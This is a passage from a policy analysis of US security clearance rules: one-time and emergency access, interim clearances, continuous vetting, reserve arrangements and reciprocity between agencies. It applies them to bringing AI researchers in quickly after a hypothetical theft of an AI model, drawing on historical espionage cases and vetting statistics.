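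But one-time access would let her see only the information needed for one task. She could not normally use classified computer systems, and any exception would require continuous monitoring. If the evidence includes experiments on the stolen model running on a classified network, she might have to tell someone else which commands to enter. The access is normally valid only in the agency that granted it, and she could not later use it as the basis for a full clearance. The department also forbids its offices to use one-time access as a substitute for an interim clearance or to fill a job that needs a clearance, so a laboratory could bring her in to answer a defined question but could not hire her this way as a regular member of the response team.

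SCI has its own emergency rules. ODNI (2008) ties eligibility for SCI to its investigative standards and the usual adjudicative guidelines, but agencies can approve temporary access in an emergency, during hostilities or in other exceptional circumstances. This access lasts until the situation ends, up to one year. It could let the researcher read the intercepted messages, if the agency that collected them judged that giving her access was worth the risk.

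The 1995 order leaves in place any statutory power an agency head has to waive the requirements for access. Presidents have more freedom, because the clearance system rests mainly on presidential orders. Leaders hurried or overrode vetting in the three cases below.

### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, chose the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in late 1942 to lead its laboratory at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer's wife, brother and former fiancée had all belonged to the Communist Party, and army security officers opposed clearing him. He ran the laboratory for months without a final clearance. On 20 July 1943, Groves ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer "without delay, irrespective of the information which you have", and called him "absolutely essential to the project".

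Groves kept Oppenheimer as director, and the laboratory tested a bomb two years later. Groves had waived only the normal consequences of the investigation. He knew what the security officers had found, and they kept watching Oppenheimer closely. Most historians see no good evidence that Oppenheimer gave secrets to the Soviet Union, but he did mislead security officers in 1943 about an approach from someone with Soviet contacts. The Atomic Energy Commission cited that episode when it revoked his clearance in 1954. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision in 2022, declaring the proceeding flawed.

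Klaus Fuchs joined by a route that probably looked safer. He was a German-born physicist and a communist who had fled to Britain. He came to the United States in late 1943 with a group of British scientists and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. Groves accepted British assurances that the group's members were reliable and did not have his own officers investigate them. This quickly gave the project physicists with experience in the subject.

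Fuchs had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. From Los Alamos he sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. He confessed in 1950. British security officers had received reports of his communist past but let him continue, in part because the project needed him. An American investigation might have missed him too, since investigators could hardly have gone to Germany in 1943 to ask about his student days. But Groves, who understood the risk he took on Oppenheimer, did not know he was taking one on Fuchs.

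### White House staff in 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed a memorandum granting immediate interim Top Secret/SCI clearances to White House staff named by the White House Counsel. The clearances could last up to six months, and the Counsel could add people or revoke their access. In the memorandum, he blamed the previous administration for a backlog that had kept new staff out of their offices and off their computers.

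The memorandum did not name any check that had to be completed before access began. It also moved the decision from trained security staff to a lawyer who worked for the president. But people could start immediately, with access to SCI that an ordinary interim clearance might not have given them. The White House has not published the list, so outsiders cannot tell how many people benefited or how many later failed their investigations. No leak has been publicly traced to anyone on the list.

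Trump's first term shows some of what can go wrong with interim clearances. Nearly a hundred White House staff were still working on them in early 2018, according to ClearanceJobs. One was Rob Porter, the staff secretary, who handled the papers that went to the president. He had worked on an interim clearance for about a year, although the FBI had told the White House that two former wives accused him of abuse. Nobody with the power to end his access acted on that information until the press reported the accusations and he resigned.

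A president could use the same power to admit AI experts within hours, which is the fastest route available. Someone would still have to decide which names go on the list. The White House had already hired the people it admitted in January 2025, but in an AI emergency it might be choosing among people it does not know.

### DOGE

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was Trump's project to cut federal spending and modernise government computer systems. An order signed on the same day as the clearance memorandum required agencies to set up DOGE teams of at least four people within thirty days and to give DOGE full and prompt access to their unclassified records and systems, as far as the law allowed. Most of this work did not need a security clearance, but the haste affected ordinary vetting, training and the controls on who could use which database.

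The teams got in quickly. Within about two weeks, a 25-year-old engineer named Marko Elez was working inside the Treasury's payment systems. Treasury officials later told a court that they had mistakenly given him permission to change a database he should only have been able to read, though they found no sign that he had used that permission. He also emailed a spreadsheet containing personal information to people outside the department without the encryption and approval its rules required. He resigned in February 2025 after The Wall Street Journal asked about racist posts linked to him, which a fuller background check might have found earlier.

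Court records showed that the Social Security Administration gave some DOGE staff access to personal data before their background checks were complete. The Supreme Court allowed DOGE's access to continue while the case went on. In January 2026, the government told the trial court that DOGE staff had shared agency data through an outside server the agency had not approved.

The case at the US Agency for International Development involved classified information. The Associated Press reported that the administration put two senior security officials on leave after they refused to let DOGE staff without the right clearances into restricted areas. Katie Miller, a DOGE spokesperson, denied that anyone had seen classified material without proper clearance. Whether or not anyone had, officials at other agencies had reason to hesitate before challenging a similar request.

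Better vetting would not have prevented all of this, because a fully cleared engineer can also receive the wrong database permissions or send a careless email. The rules for one-time access protect better against such mistakes because they limit a newcomer to specified information and keep her off classified computers. The DOGE teams, by contrast, had broad access to live systems, and the staff who would normally have checked their work were under pressure to let them in.

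## What does vetting catch, and what does hurrying it risk?

Background investigations are good at finding debts, criminal records and lies on the questionnaire, but they rarely find spies. An agency that hurries the researcher's vetting gives up some protection, though less than it might fear. The risk depends mainly on what she could see.

A security officer could still make a strong case for waiting. A foreign intelligence service will seldom have a better chance to get someone inside than during a crisis, when the agency is taking in strangers and its staff are too busy to watch them. The service also has more to gain, since a source on the response team could report what the government knows about the theft and what it plans to do. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) report in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* that the number of Americans spying for the Soviet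 Union grew from several dozen in the 1930s to several hundred during the Second World War, when Washington was hiring very quickly.

Clearing the wrong person can also do lasting damage. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in the mid-1980s, when she was a part-time graduate student. She became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and reported to Havana for 17 years. Kendall Myers, another Cuban agent, joined the State Department after a Cuban official told him to find work with classified access. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes both cases. Losing one researcher for a few weeks seems minor by comparison, but Montes and Myers both got their clearances through the normal process, so a longer wait would not have kept them out.

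### What the extra months find

The best evidence on what quick checks miss is an October 2017 letter from the Defense Security Service to Congress, which gives more detail about the 486 contractor staff whom the government refused clearances that year. The quick checks had already stopped 321 of them, about two-thirds, from getting interim clearances. Of the 165 who did get interim clearances, 151 had concealed a problem that only the full investigation revealed. One man hid a misdemeanour conviction that had begun as a charge of raping a child. The FBI searches missed the arrest, but a check with local police found it.

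Payne, the service's director, told a conference that he was withdrawing interim clearances every week. Nextgov's *Murderers, Pedophiles Among Applicants Issued Interim Security Clearances, Defense Official Says* (2017) quotes him saying that people were getting access with "only the minimum amount of investigation". He was arguing for faster investigations, but his examples are also a reason to wait for the result before granting access.

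Most of the 486 refusals had little to do with foreign governments. Adjudicators cited money problems in 378 cases, or 78 percent. They cited personal conduct, which includes dishonesty, in 102 cases, drug use in 66, criminal conduct in 63 and foreign influence in 33. Some cases had several grounds, and none of the listed grounds was disloyalty to the United States. Debt is still sensible to check, because money is the most common motive among known American spies. But these are mostly people who might be open to bribery or pressure, and the figures don't show how many would have leaked anything.

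### How often the government refuses people

The government publishes no current refusal rate. ODNI's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gives rates for seven agencies, ranging from zero at the Defense Intelligence Agency and 0.1 percent at the FBI to 6.1 percent at the National Security Agency and 8.5 percent at the CIA. The FBI drops many unsuitable applicants before their cases reach the clearance stage, and these don't count as refusals, so the gap between its rate and the CIA's overstates any difference in strictness.

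The Defense Department's figures on clearance denials conflict. Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, found an official count of 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021, or 0.2 percent, but many of those cases were not about clearances. DCSA (2021) presented slides in October showing 2,529 denials and revocations among about 180,800 decisions on contractors alone, or 1.4 percent. Contractors can't have more refusals than the whole caseload, so either at least one count is wrong or the two use different definitions.

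An older figure supports the higher rate. ClearanceJobs (2021) reported, from a records request, that the department denied or revoked about 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019. Jones reports that the department took about 2.36 million adjudicative actions from 2012 to 2018, or roughly 337,000 a year. Dividing the first annual figure by the second gives 1.7 percent, though the periods differ. One or two percent is a reasonable guess for defence cases, but it mixes new applicants with people who lost a clearance they already held.

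Some of these refusals are mistakes, or at least close calls. Of 462 appeals against Defense Department denials in 2021, 127 succeeded, according to ClearanceJobs' *Top reasons for security clearance denial in 2021* (2022). That is more than a quarter, although people with good cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Nobody knows how many people vetting deters. A person with something to hide may never apply if she expects investigators to call her former employers, so she will not appear in these statistics. Deterrence could be vetting's main benefit. An interim clearance should preserve much of it, because the full investigation still follows, but one-time access probably preserves less.

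### What is known about Americans who spied

The Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has studied known spies since the 1980s. Herbig's 2017 study for the centre covers 209 Americans who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2015. When they began, 138 held a security clearance and 62 did not; the status of the other nine is unknown. At least 12 of the 62 had previously held a clearance and offered secrets they remembered or documents they had kept. Nearly three-quarters of the 209 had passed vetting at some point.

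Most of these spies were probably not planning to spy when they applied for a clearance. Herbig and Wiskoff, who studied 150 spies up to 2001, give no exact count but conclude that very few people seek a clearance in order to spy. About 27 percent of the spies in their study had gone through a divorce, a bereavement or some other upheaval in the months before they started spying. An investigator can't discover an intention that the applicant has not yet formed, which is one reason the government now uses continuous vetting.

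Vetting also missed people who were already spying. At least six of the 150 obtained or kept a clearance while spying. James Clark had been part of a spy ring for ten years when he lied about his involvement in communist groups and received a Secret clearance. James Hall, an army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations despite living lavishly while he sold documents to the Soviet Union and East Germany.

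In at least one case, waiting for a clearance helped. Edward Buchanan, an Air Force student, offered secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union in 1985 while his Top Secret clearance was still in process. Air Force investigators caught him in a sting before he had any classified documents to sell. If the Air Force had rushed his clearance, he might have had some by then.

The researcher would have little time to become disillusioned or fall into debt during a two-month assignment. The greater danger is that she already works for a foreign intelligence service when she arrives, and the PERSEREC cases suggest that ordinary vetting is poor at detecting this. She could also, years later, sell what she remembers, and an investigation before she starts could hardly predict that.

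These studies probably make vetting look worse than it is. They include only publicly known spies, so they miss people whom vetting kept out and spies whom nobody has caught. They also lack a comparison group of loyal employees. Four-fifths of the 150 spies had shown at least one of the warning signs in the adjudicative guidelines, but many people who never commit espionage show them too. Herbig and Wiskoff warn that the signs cannot predict espionage by themselves.

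### Why tests for rare threats produce false alarms

Some intelligence agencies would also give the researcher a polygraph test, which measures heart rate and other physical responses while she answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The council assumed the test was more accurate than the evidence suggests real polygraphs are.

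If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, about 16 percent of loyal employees would fail too:

9,990 × 0.16 ≈ 1,598 loyal people

Of the 1,606 people who would fail, only about one in 200 would be a spy. If examiners set a higher bar for failing, so that only 39 loyal people failed, they would catch just 2 of the spies and miss the other 8.

There are so many false alarms because loyal people vastly outnumber spies, and they would still do so in a crisis. If spies became ten times as common, the first version of the test would catch 80 of the 100 spies, but about 1,584 loyal people would also fail, so 95 percent of the alarms would still be false.

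A pass is more informative. Two spies remain among the 8,394 people who pass, so a person who passes has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of being a spy, down from 1 in 1,000. Testing an emergency team of 20 experts would cut the chance of including a spy from about 2 percent to 0.4 percent, but it would also fail about three loyal experts, and the team might not be able to replace them in time.

The National Research Council advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph test only as a reason to investigate further. An agency with months to spare can do that, but in an emergency it may have to choose between excluding the expert and ignoring the result. The council also noted that stalling the careers of loyal employees deprives the country of their contributions to national security. The Energy Department later cut its testing programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500,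 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

Similar reasoning applies to foreign contacts. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 44 percent of the spies they studied had foreign relatives, friends or business ties. Foreign intelligence services had recruited two-fifths of that group, compared with 6 percent of the other spies, so officials have good reason to ask about foreign ties. But AI research is so international that a rule against such ties would exclude a large share of researchers, almost all of them presumably loyal.

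### Comparing the risk with the cost of delay

An agency should hurry if the work it would lose by waiting is worth more than the damage it would expect waiting to prevent:

value of work lost > chance she is harmful × chance vetting would catch her × damage she would do

The middle term on the right matters because waiting doesn't help against a spy who would pass anyway.

Nobody has good numbers for all of these terms, so the figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the answer changes. Suppose full vetting would catch half of all harmful newcomers but take longer than the researcher's assignment, so waiting means losing all her work. The table measures work and damage in weeks of her full-time work.

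| Access | Work lost by waiting | Damage if she is harmful | Expected damage prevented by waiting, if 1 in 1,000 newcomers is harmful | The same, if 1 in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified evidence only | 3 | 200 | 0.1 | 1 |
| One classified file, read under supervision | 6 | 2,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Free use of a classified network | 8 | 100,000 | 50 | 500 |

If one newcomer in 1,000 is harmful, the agency should let a newcomer start immediately on the unclassified evidence or the supervised file, but should not give her free use of the network. If a hostile service is trying hard to get its people hired and the figure is one in 100, only the unclassified work is worth the risk of letting her start immediately.

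The known cases suggest that one in 1,000 is already pessimistic. In Herbig's study, only 37 people with clearances began spying between 1990 and 2015, or between one and two a year. In October 2015, 4.2 million people were eligible for classified access. Counting uncaught spies would raise the figure, and unvetted people may be riskier than vetted ones. Refusals after interim clearances are more common, at about one in 485, but most of the people refused probably had debts or other personal problems.

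How the agency recruits can also affect the risk of hiring a spy. A foreign intelligence service could more easily place an agent among people answering a public appeal than get officials to pick one particular professor.

The agency could also give her the supervised file after 24 days of quick checks, instead of letting her in today or waiting for full vetting. She would still have time for about 3.6 of the 6 weeks' worth of work. Suppose one newcomer in 100 is harmful and the quick checks catch two-thirds of what full vetting would, as they did among the 486 refusals. The remaining avoidable damage would then be about 3.3 weeks, so starting her after the quick checks would be slightly better than waiting. But a trained agent would probably get past quick checks more often than someone with bad debts, so the decision could easily go the other way.

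### Limits and supervision in place of vetting

Vetting lowers the chance of admitting someone who will do harm, and limits on access reduce the damage that person can do. Under the table's assumptions, vetting halves the expected damage, while giving the researcher one supervised file instead of the whole network cuts it by a factor of fifty. Access limits also take effect on her first day, and they work even against a spy who would pass any investigation.

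Herbig and Wiskoff likewise conclude that much of the risk comes from the job and its location. After a Marine guard at the US embassy in Moscow gave secrets to the Soviet Union, the Marine Corps stopped sending inexperienced guards to posts in the Eastern Bloc. Colleagues can also help detect spies. Co-workers reported Michael Allen, a Navy clerk in the Philippines, after he photocopied too much and boasted about foreign agents. Investigators then filmed him stuffing classified documents into his clothes.

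But supervisors have to pay attention. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant who spied for East Germany, said that colleagues twice walked in while he was photographing documents, apologised for disturbing him and left. During a crisis, the people qualified to supervise the researcher may have the least time to do it. Supervision at work also would not have stopped Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submariner who wrote down secrets from memory for FBI agents he thought were working for Russia.

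Officials may also be slow to remove people already in sensitive posts. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes what the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found. The department denies that the employees spent years in national security posts without appropriate vetting. An end date like the one the 1995 order requires for single-project clearances would avoid this problem for the researcher, because her access would stop without anyone having to act.

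## Can someone with no cleared job stay cleared?

A person who leaves a cleared job loses access to classified information at once, but for up to 24 months a new sponsor can usually restart the clearance within days. After that, the person normally needs a new investigation. An expert who wants to stay ready for longer has to keep some official role that requires access, even if it takes only a few weeks a year.

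Suppose the university researcher gets her Top Secret clearance, works for the agency on the stolen AI model and leaves on 1 August 2027. If thieves steal another model in the spring of 2029, the agency could probably have her back at work quickly, but by the spring of 2030 she may have to start the clearance process again.

### How continuous vetting works

While she works for the agency, continuous vetting software compares her details with records on crime, terrorism, suspicious financial activity, credit and foreign travel, and with public records such as bankruptcies. It also checks other agencies' decisions about her eligibility. The same package includes two FBI services (DCSA, 2025). One searches the bureau's files for her name. The other, Rap Back, keeps her fingerprints on file and notifies the government if police later fingerprint her.

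A match raises an alert. DCSA staff check that the record is about her and whether the government already knows about it, since cleared people have to report their own arrests and similar events. If the matter is new and serious enough, they ask her or her employer's security officer to explain, or send an investigator. An adjudicator then decides whether she keeps her clearance. Knouff (2025), in *Continuous Vetting Enrollment and Purged Records*, told agencies to treat anything that happened after the last recorded investigation as new information, which someone must investigate and adjudicate.

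These checks work best on events that are recorded in an American database. They would probably catch a drunk-driving arrest, but not a co-author abroad who has started working for a foreign army. The government relies on cleared people to report changes of that kind. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) requires contractors' staff to submit a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. People with Secret clearances used to face a reinvestigation only every ten years, so they now fill in the form twice as often.

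Local police records are another weak point. DCSA plans a fuller service that adds periodic checks of local police records and conduct at work. But the Performance Accountability Council does not expect people in national security posts to move to the final version of continuous vetting until fiscal 2028. The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "poor", partly because of delays in improving continuous vetting.

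Nearly everyone with a clearance is already enrolled in continuous vetting. *All DOD personnel now receive continuous security vetting* (Vergun, 2021) reported that DCSA had enrolled about 3.6 million Defense Department clearance holders, including service members. Enrollment has been slower for public trust posts, which carry sensitive duties but no classified access. OPM's deadline for those posts was September 2025, but in March 2026 *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* (Knouff, 2026) was still telling agencies to finish enrolling them. By the end of June 2026, 54 percent of people in public trust posts were enrolled, compared with 78 percent of the whole workforce, including people in low-risk jobs. The council wants everyone enrolled by September 2028.

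Agencies were scheduling very few of the old reinvestigations by the time DCSA stopped offering them in June 2026. They scheduled 7,716 from January to March 2025 and 73 from April to June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. DCSA is still finishing some that agencies ordered earlier.

Continuous vetting is also cheap, so its cost is a poor reason to drop a useful expert from the system. An agency outside the War Department pays DCSA $6.95 a month for each person enrolled, or $83.40 a year. A new Top Secret-level investigation costs the agency $5,890, enough to keep somebody enrolled for 70 years.

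### Alerts without a deadline

Continuous vetting can produce an alert about an employee at any time, and DCSA has no agreed time limit for resolving it. ClearanceJobs reported that companies raised this with DCSA at a meeting of the government and industry committee on industrial security. An employee with an open alert often keeps working in a trusted post, but a move to a new contract or a special access programme can stall until DCSA closes the case.

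DCSA officials answered that some alerts concern people who have changed employers or left trusted work and are hard to reach. The companies suggested involving their security officers earlier, because investigators sometimes contact the employee directly and the security officer usually knows where that person now works. DCSA agreed to consider the idea and to develop better figures on how it handles alerts.

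Contractors' staff account for about 984,000 enrolments, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies about 3.9 million people enrolled. In the spring of 2026, 27,000 alert cases were awaiting further investigation, about one for every 146 people enrolled. If the members of a reserve of 500 AI experts were typical, three or four would have an open case at any given time, as a rough estimate. They may well have more, because AI researchers tend to travel and collaborate abroad more than most cleared staff.

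Losing four people out of 500 would not cripple a response, unless one of them was the only expert on the stolen model. The agency could reduce that risk by regularly reviewing open alerts before it needs to call people up.

### What happens when the job ends

On her last day, the researcher returns any classified material, and a security officer reminds her that the secrecy agreement still binds her. The 1995 order in the Federal Register requires agencies to end access when the need for it ends, but her eligibility does not end with her access. The War Department's count of eligible people includes some who have left but remain in the records.

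Contractors usually call this state "loss of jurisdiction" (LOJ), which means that no employer is responsible for the person's record any longer. It is an administrative label, not a punishment. According to *Sitting in LOJ?*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, a new employer with approval for classified work can reverse it by taking over the record and asking DCSA to recertify the person, which generally takes about three business days. After a break of 24 months or more, the employer must request a new initial investigation.

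The researcher still can't do any of this herself. If she returns to a university that does no classified work, her eligibility stays dormant until an agency or approved company wants her for cleared work.

The 1995 order tells agencies to reapprove former government employees who left no more than two years ago and whose last investigation is no more than five years old. Each person must certify that nothing relevant has changed, and a record check must turn up nothing unfavourable. National Security Law Firm quotes a federal rule under which the agency reviews a returning person's case and reinvestigates only if the review suggests the person may no longer meet the standards. A researcher who has spent 20 months working with new foreign co-authors might not get through that review in a few days.

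The age of the investigation can matter as much as the length of the break. *The 24-Month Clock*, from the same job site, notes that agencies need not accept another agency's investigation if it is more than seven years old. It also says that people who stay with a cleared company but stop needing access can usually regain it much more easily than people who leave the company.

Some agencies are stricter. For organisations regulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, *Reinstatement of access authorization* requires that the person has stayed with the same employer throughout and that no more than 24 months have passed. The last investigation can be at most five years old for Top Secret or Q, and ten for Secret or L. If the researcher had been cleared under this rule, she would no longer qualify for simple reinstatement from the day she changed employers.

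Letting people return to cleared work without a new investigation carries some risk. The US Navy gave Aaron Alexis, a full-time reservist, a Secret clearance in 2008. Police in Texas arrested him in 2010 after he fired a gun through his ceiling. He left the Navy in January 2011, and a defence contractor hired him about 20 months later. His eligibility was still valid, so he did not need a new investigation. In September 2013 he killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. The attack added to the pressure for continuous vetting, which might have flagged the arrest.

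### Do the new rules allow a longer gap?

The government's reform programme includes a procedure called Re-establishment of Trust for people who return after a break. ClearanceJobs Blog's *New Vetting Scenarios Designed to Speed Up On-Boarding* gives the new limits:

| Length of break | Current practice | Under Re-establishment of Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under 24 months | Review and recertification | New questionnaire and fingerprints |
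| 24 to 36 months | New investigation | New questionnaire and fingerprints |
| 36 months to 5 years | New investigation | New questionnaire and selected checks by DCSA |

If a review of the questionnaire raises concerns, the researcher may still need a new investigation. Otherwise, the researcher could return after light checks until August 2030, and after somewhat heavier ones until August 2032. This would be a large improvement for a reserve, because someone who served in one emergency would remain easy to recall for three years instead of two.

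The figures deserve some caution because they come from a trade blog. OPM's *Suitability and Fitness Processing Manual* (2026) defines Re-establishment of Trust without giving a number of months, and leaves the agency to determine "the appropriate level of vetting" in line with other policies.

The change is also late. In its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Implementation Strategy Endorsement* (2022), the Performance Accountability Council expected agencies to be using the procedure in fiscal 2024. ODNI and OPM issued guidance on it in January 2024, according to *Personnel Vetting QPR FY24 Q2* (2024), but DCSA's central records system was not due to handle such cases until September 2026. The new limits also depend on DCSA's move to a simpler set of investigations, which the council has given investigating agencies until September 2027 to offer. An agency planning in December 2026 would be wise to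 assume the limit is still 24 months.

If the agency left the researcher enrolled in continuous vetting, her break might not begin until it removed her. The ClearanceJobs Blog post suggests this by treating a break as the period when a person is no longer under continuous vetting. This would also make sense as policy. The main reason for a time limit on breaks is that the government stops learning about people after they leave, and continuous vetting would keep it informed.

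But OPM says continuous vetting lasts "throughout an individual's affiliation" with the government, and it makes agencies responsible for enrolling and unenrolling people. Agencies also pay for each month a person is enrolled. The researcher would probably need a continuing tie to the agency, such as an appointment as an occasional consultant, to stay enrolled legitimately.

The 1995 order lets the government look at some records after a person's access ends. Cleared people must consent to inquiries into their finances, credit and foreign travel while they have access and for three years afterwards. But agencies can use that consent only in certain circumstances, such as when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a leak or the person has unexplained wealth. It does not authorise routine monitoring of everyone who might be useful again.

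### Is a possible call-up a "foreseeable need"?

A continuing tie is not enough, because the agency must also justify her eligibility. The order requires agencies to keep the number of eligible people "to the minimum required for the conduct of agency functions". The "demonstrated, foreseeable need" test and the ban on requests beyond actual requirements would apply to reservists too.

A strict reading would exclude most reservists. An AI emergency might not happen for years, and the agency might then call somebody else. Until they were called, reservists would have no classified work to do. An official could refuse the request on the grounds that a need which may never arise is neither demonstrated nor actual.

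The case for a looser reading rests partly on the word "foreseeable", which doesn't mean certain or immediate. A hospital can foresee that it will need its emergency generator without knowing when the power will fail. The order also defines an employee broadly enough to include anyone who acts for an agency, if the agency's head so decides. Each agency works out how many cleared people its functions require, and preparing for emergencies is a normal government function.

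The answer may depend on whether officials consider one reservist or the whole group. Suppose an agency sees a 10 percent chance each year of an AI emergency in which it would call up half its reserve. Each reservist would then have a 5 percent chance of being needed in any year, and about a 23 percent chance over five years. For any one person, that need sounds speculative. But for the group as a whole, if the agency would need 50 experts and expects only half of its reservists to be free and suitable, it has to clear at least 100 people to be reasonably sure of getting them.

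The agency could strengthen its case by giving the reservists classified work before any emergency, such as a yearly classified exercise, so that their need for access has a date and a purpose. It could also name in its emergency plan the post each person would fill, and review the list annually. A general register of people who might be helpful would be much harder to defend. The order also forbids clearing people just so they can move around the agency's building more easily, if the agency can reasonably keep them away from classified information.

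Official practice also favours the looser reading. The War Department counts eligible people with access separately from eligible people without it, and both groups have been growing. The figures show that eligibility without current access is common, but they don't prove that officials would approve a new class of reservists, because some people in the second group have simply left their jobs.

An agency would probably be a better sponsor than an AI company. The industrial security rule bans building up a "cache" of cleared employees, which would make it hard for a company to clear staff just in case. If government lawyers took the strict view of the order, the president could amend it to include reservists without waiting for Congress.

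### People who already hold clearances for occasional work

The government has cleared part-time and occasional workers for decades. The arrangements below differ mainly in how often people do classified work.

| Arrangement | Who sponsors the person | What keeps the clearance alive |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling military reservists | Their military service | A post that requires a clearance |
| Individual Ready Reserve | Their military service, if it recalls them | Usually nothing beyond the remaining period of eligibility |
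| Intermittent consultants | The agency that appoints them | A current appointment with a need for access |
| JASON science advisers | A government department, through a contractor | Continued membership and classified studies |
| Staff of infrastructure firms | The Department of Homeland Security | A security role at a firm that needs threat information |

**Drilling military reservists** typically train one weekend a month and about two weeks a year. If a reservist's post requires a clearance, the service sponsors it and keeps the person in continuous vetting between training periods. These reservists are probably the best precedent for an AI reserve, because they have ordinary jobs and would need much of their access only if mobilised. But their fixed posts and regular duties make the need for access easy to demonstrate.

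The arrangement works on a large scale. The United States has mobilised hundreds of thousands of reservists since 2001, but there seem to be no public figures on how many of them arrived with a clearance that was out of date or too low for the task.

AI experts can join this system directly. In June 2025, the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, including Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. They were to advise the Army part-time while keeping their civilian careers. But few academics are likely to want a military rank, and some AI researchers would object to it on principle.

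The Individual Ready Reserve consists mostly of people who have left active or part-time service but must still answer a call-up for some years. They don't normally train, although their service can order them to attend a short annual muster. Since they have no regular duties, they usually have no current need for classified information, and their eligibility can lapse much as a civilian's does, even while they remain subject to call-up.

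It also does not guarantee that people will come when called. When the Army recalled several thousand members of this reserve for Iraq and Afghanistan in 2004, many asked for a delay or an exemption. If an AI reserve were little more than a list of names, some of its experts could be unavailable and others no longer cleared.

**Intermittent consultants** work for an agency on the days it needs them. Many serve as special government employees, a legal category for people an agency expects to employ for no more than 130 days in a year. The agency can sponsor a consultant for a clearance as it would a full-time employee. Consulting may be the simplest way for the researcher to stay cleared after August 2027. The agency would reappoint her each year, bring her in for an exercise or a few days of advice, and keep her in continuous vetting.

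The appointment depends heavily on the people in charge. If her contact at the agency retires or the office loses its budget, it may lapse and the 24 months will begin. Consultants also have to follow conflict-of-interest rules, which could be a bigger problem than the clearance for someone with shares in an AI company.

**JASON** is a group of several dozen scientists, mostly university professors, who have advised the US government since 1960. They keep their academic jobs and do much of their work together over several weeks each summer. Most have clearances, and some of their studies are classified. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, has long managed the group's contract. JASON has also studied AI, including in a public 2017 report for the Defense Department.

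For more than sixty years, JASON has shown that leading academics will go through vetting and maintain their clearances if the work interests them. Members choose their own colleagues, which helps protect the group's independence but also keeps it small. The annual studies give each member a recurring need for access, so officials do not have to justify the clearances with a hypothetical emergency.

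This model's weakness is that it relies on one main contract. In 2019, the Defense Department decided to end its contract with MITRE for JASON's work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, provided a temporary contract, and another Pentagon office later took over. If neither had done so, dozens of advisers could have lost the basis for their access at the same time. A reserve would be safer if more than one agency could sponsor its members.

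**Infrastructure staff** can get clearances through a Department of Homeland Security programme for companies that run power grids, banks, communications networks and other essential services. Officials nominate people responsible for protecting those systems, and the department sponsors them, usually at the Secret level. Their employers don't need approval to hold classified material, because the staff can read it or attend briefings in government buildings.

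This is the closest match for an AI company with no classified contracts. Its head of security could learn about a threat to the company's models without the company first going through months of vetting. The clearance lasts only while the person has the relevant job, so someone who moved from security to ordinary research would probably lose it.

The programme has not satisfied the companies it serves. In 2017, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of senior executives and officials who advised the president, called for much faster clearances for owners of the most critical computer systems and easier access to rooms where they could discuss intelligence. The programme was also designed to warn companies about threats they face, whereas a specialist from one AI company helping the government investigate a theft at a competitor would need access to quite different information,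 and the competitor might object.

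## Why must a cleared person wait again at another agency?

Under a practice called reciprocity, federal agencies are supposed to accept each other's clearances within five business days. Some transfers take only two days. But the official count leaves out the slowest steps, such as polygraph tests and suitability checks. With those included, a cleared person can still wait weeks or months to start work at a second agency.

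Congress required agencies to accept each other's clearances, a practice called reciprocity, in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. Agencies were slow to comply, and Congress later asked for a plan, which became ODNI's *Strategy and Schedule for Security Clearance Reciprocity*. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) described how agencies had long reinvestigated people whom other agencies had already cleared. Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, tried to end these repeat investigations in November 2018 with a directive, SEAD 7.

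Under ODNI's *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018), the directive's full title, an agency must look for an existing clearance and normally accept it for work at the same level or below. The new agency may ask what has changed since the person last filled in the long questionnaire. It may not demand a new questionnaire, reread the old file or start new checks unless one of these exceptions applies:

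| Situation | What the new agency may do |
|---|---|
| The clearance is interim, limited or one-time | Refuse to accept it |
| The last investigation is more than seven years old | Refuse it, or accept it and start a reinvestigation at once |
| The first agency made an exception to the usual standards, for instance by attaching conditions | Make its own assessment of the risk |
| New information suggests the person may no longer qualify | Investigate and decide again |
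| The job requires a polygraph test the person has not taken | Accept the clearance provisionally, then test |
| The job involves SCI, a special access programme or Restricted Data, and the person has a serious disqualifying record, such as a long prison term | Refuse to accept the clearance |
| The intelligence director has approved extra requirements for that agency | Apply them |
| Another agency has denied, revoked or suspended the clearance | Refuse to accept it |

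The seven-year limit is hard to reconcile with the end of routine reinvestigations, though the intelligence director can set a different limit. The directive gives the person being transferred no right to appeal to a court if an agency ignores the rule, but the director can settle disputes between agencies.

### Following one transfer

Suppose an engineer at a defence contractor holds a final Top Secret clearance. On Tuesday 1 December 2026, an Energy Department laboratory asks to borrow him for two months to help examine the stolen AI model. He needs the department's equivalent, a Q clearance.

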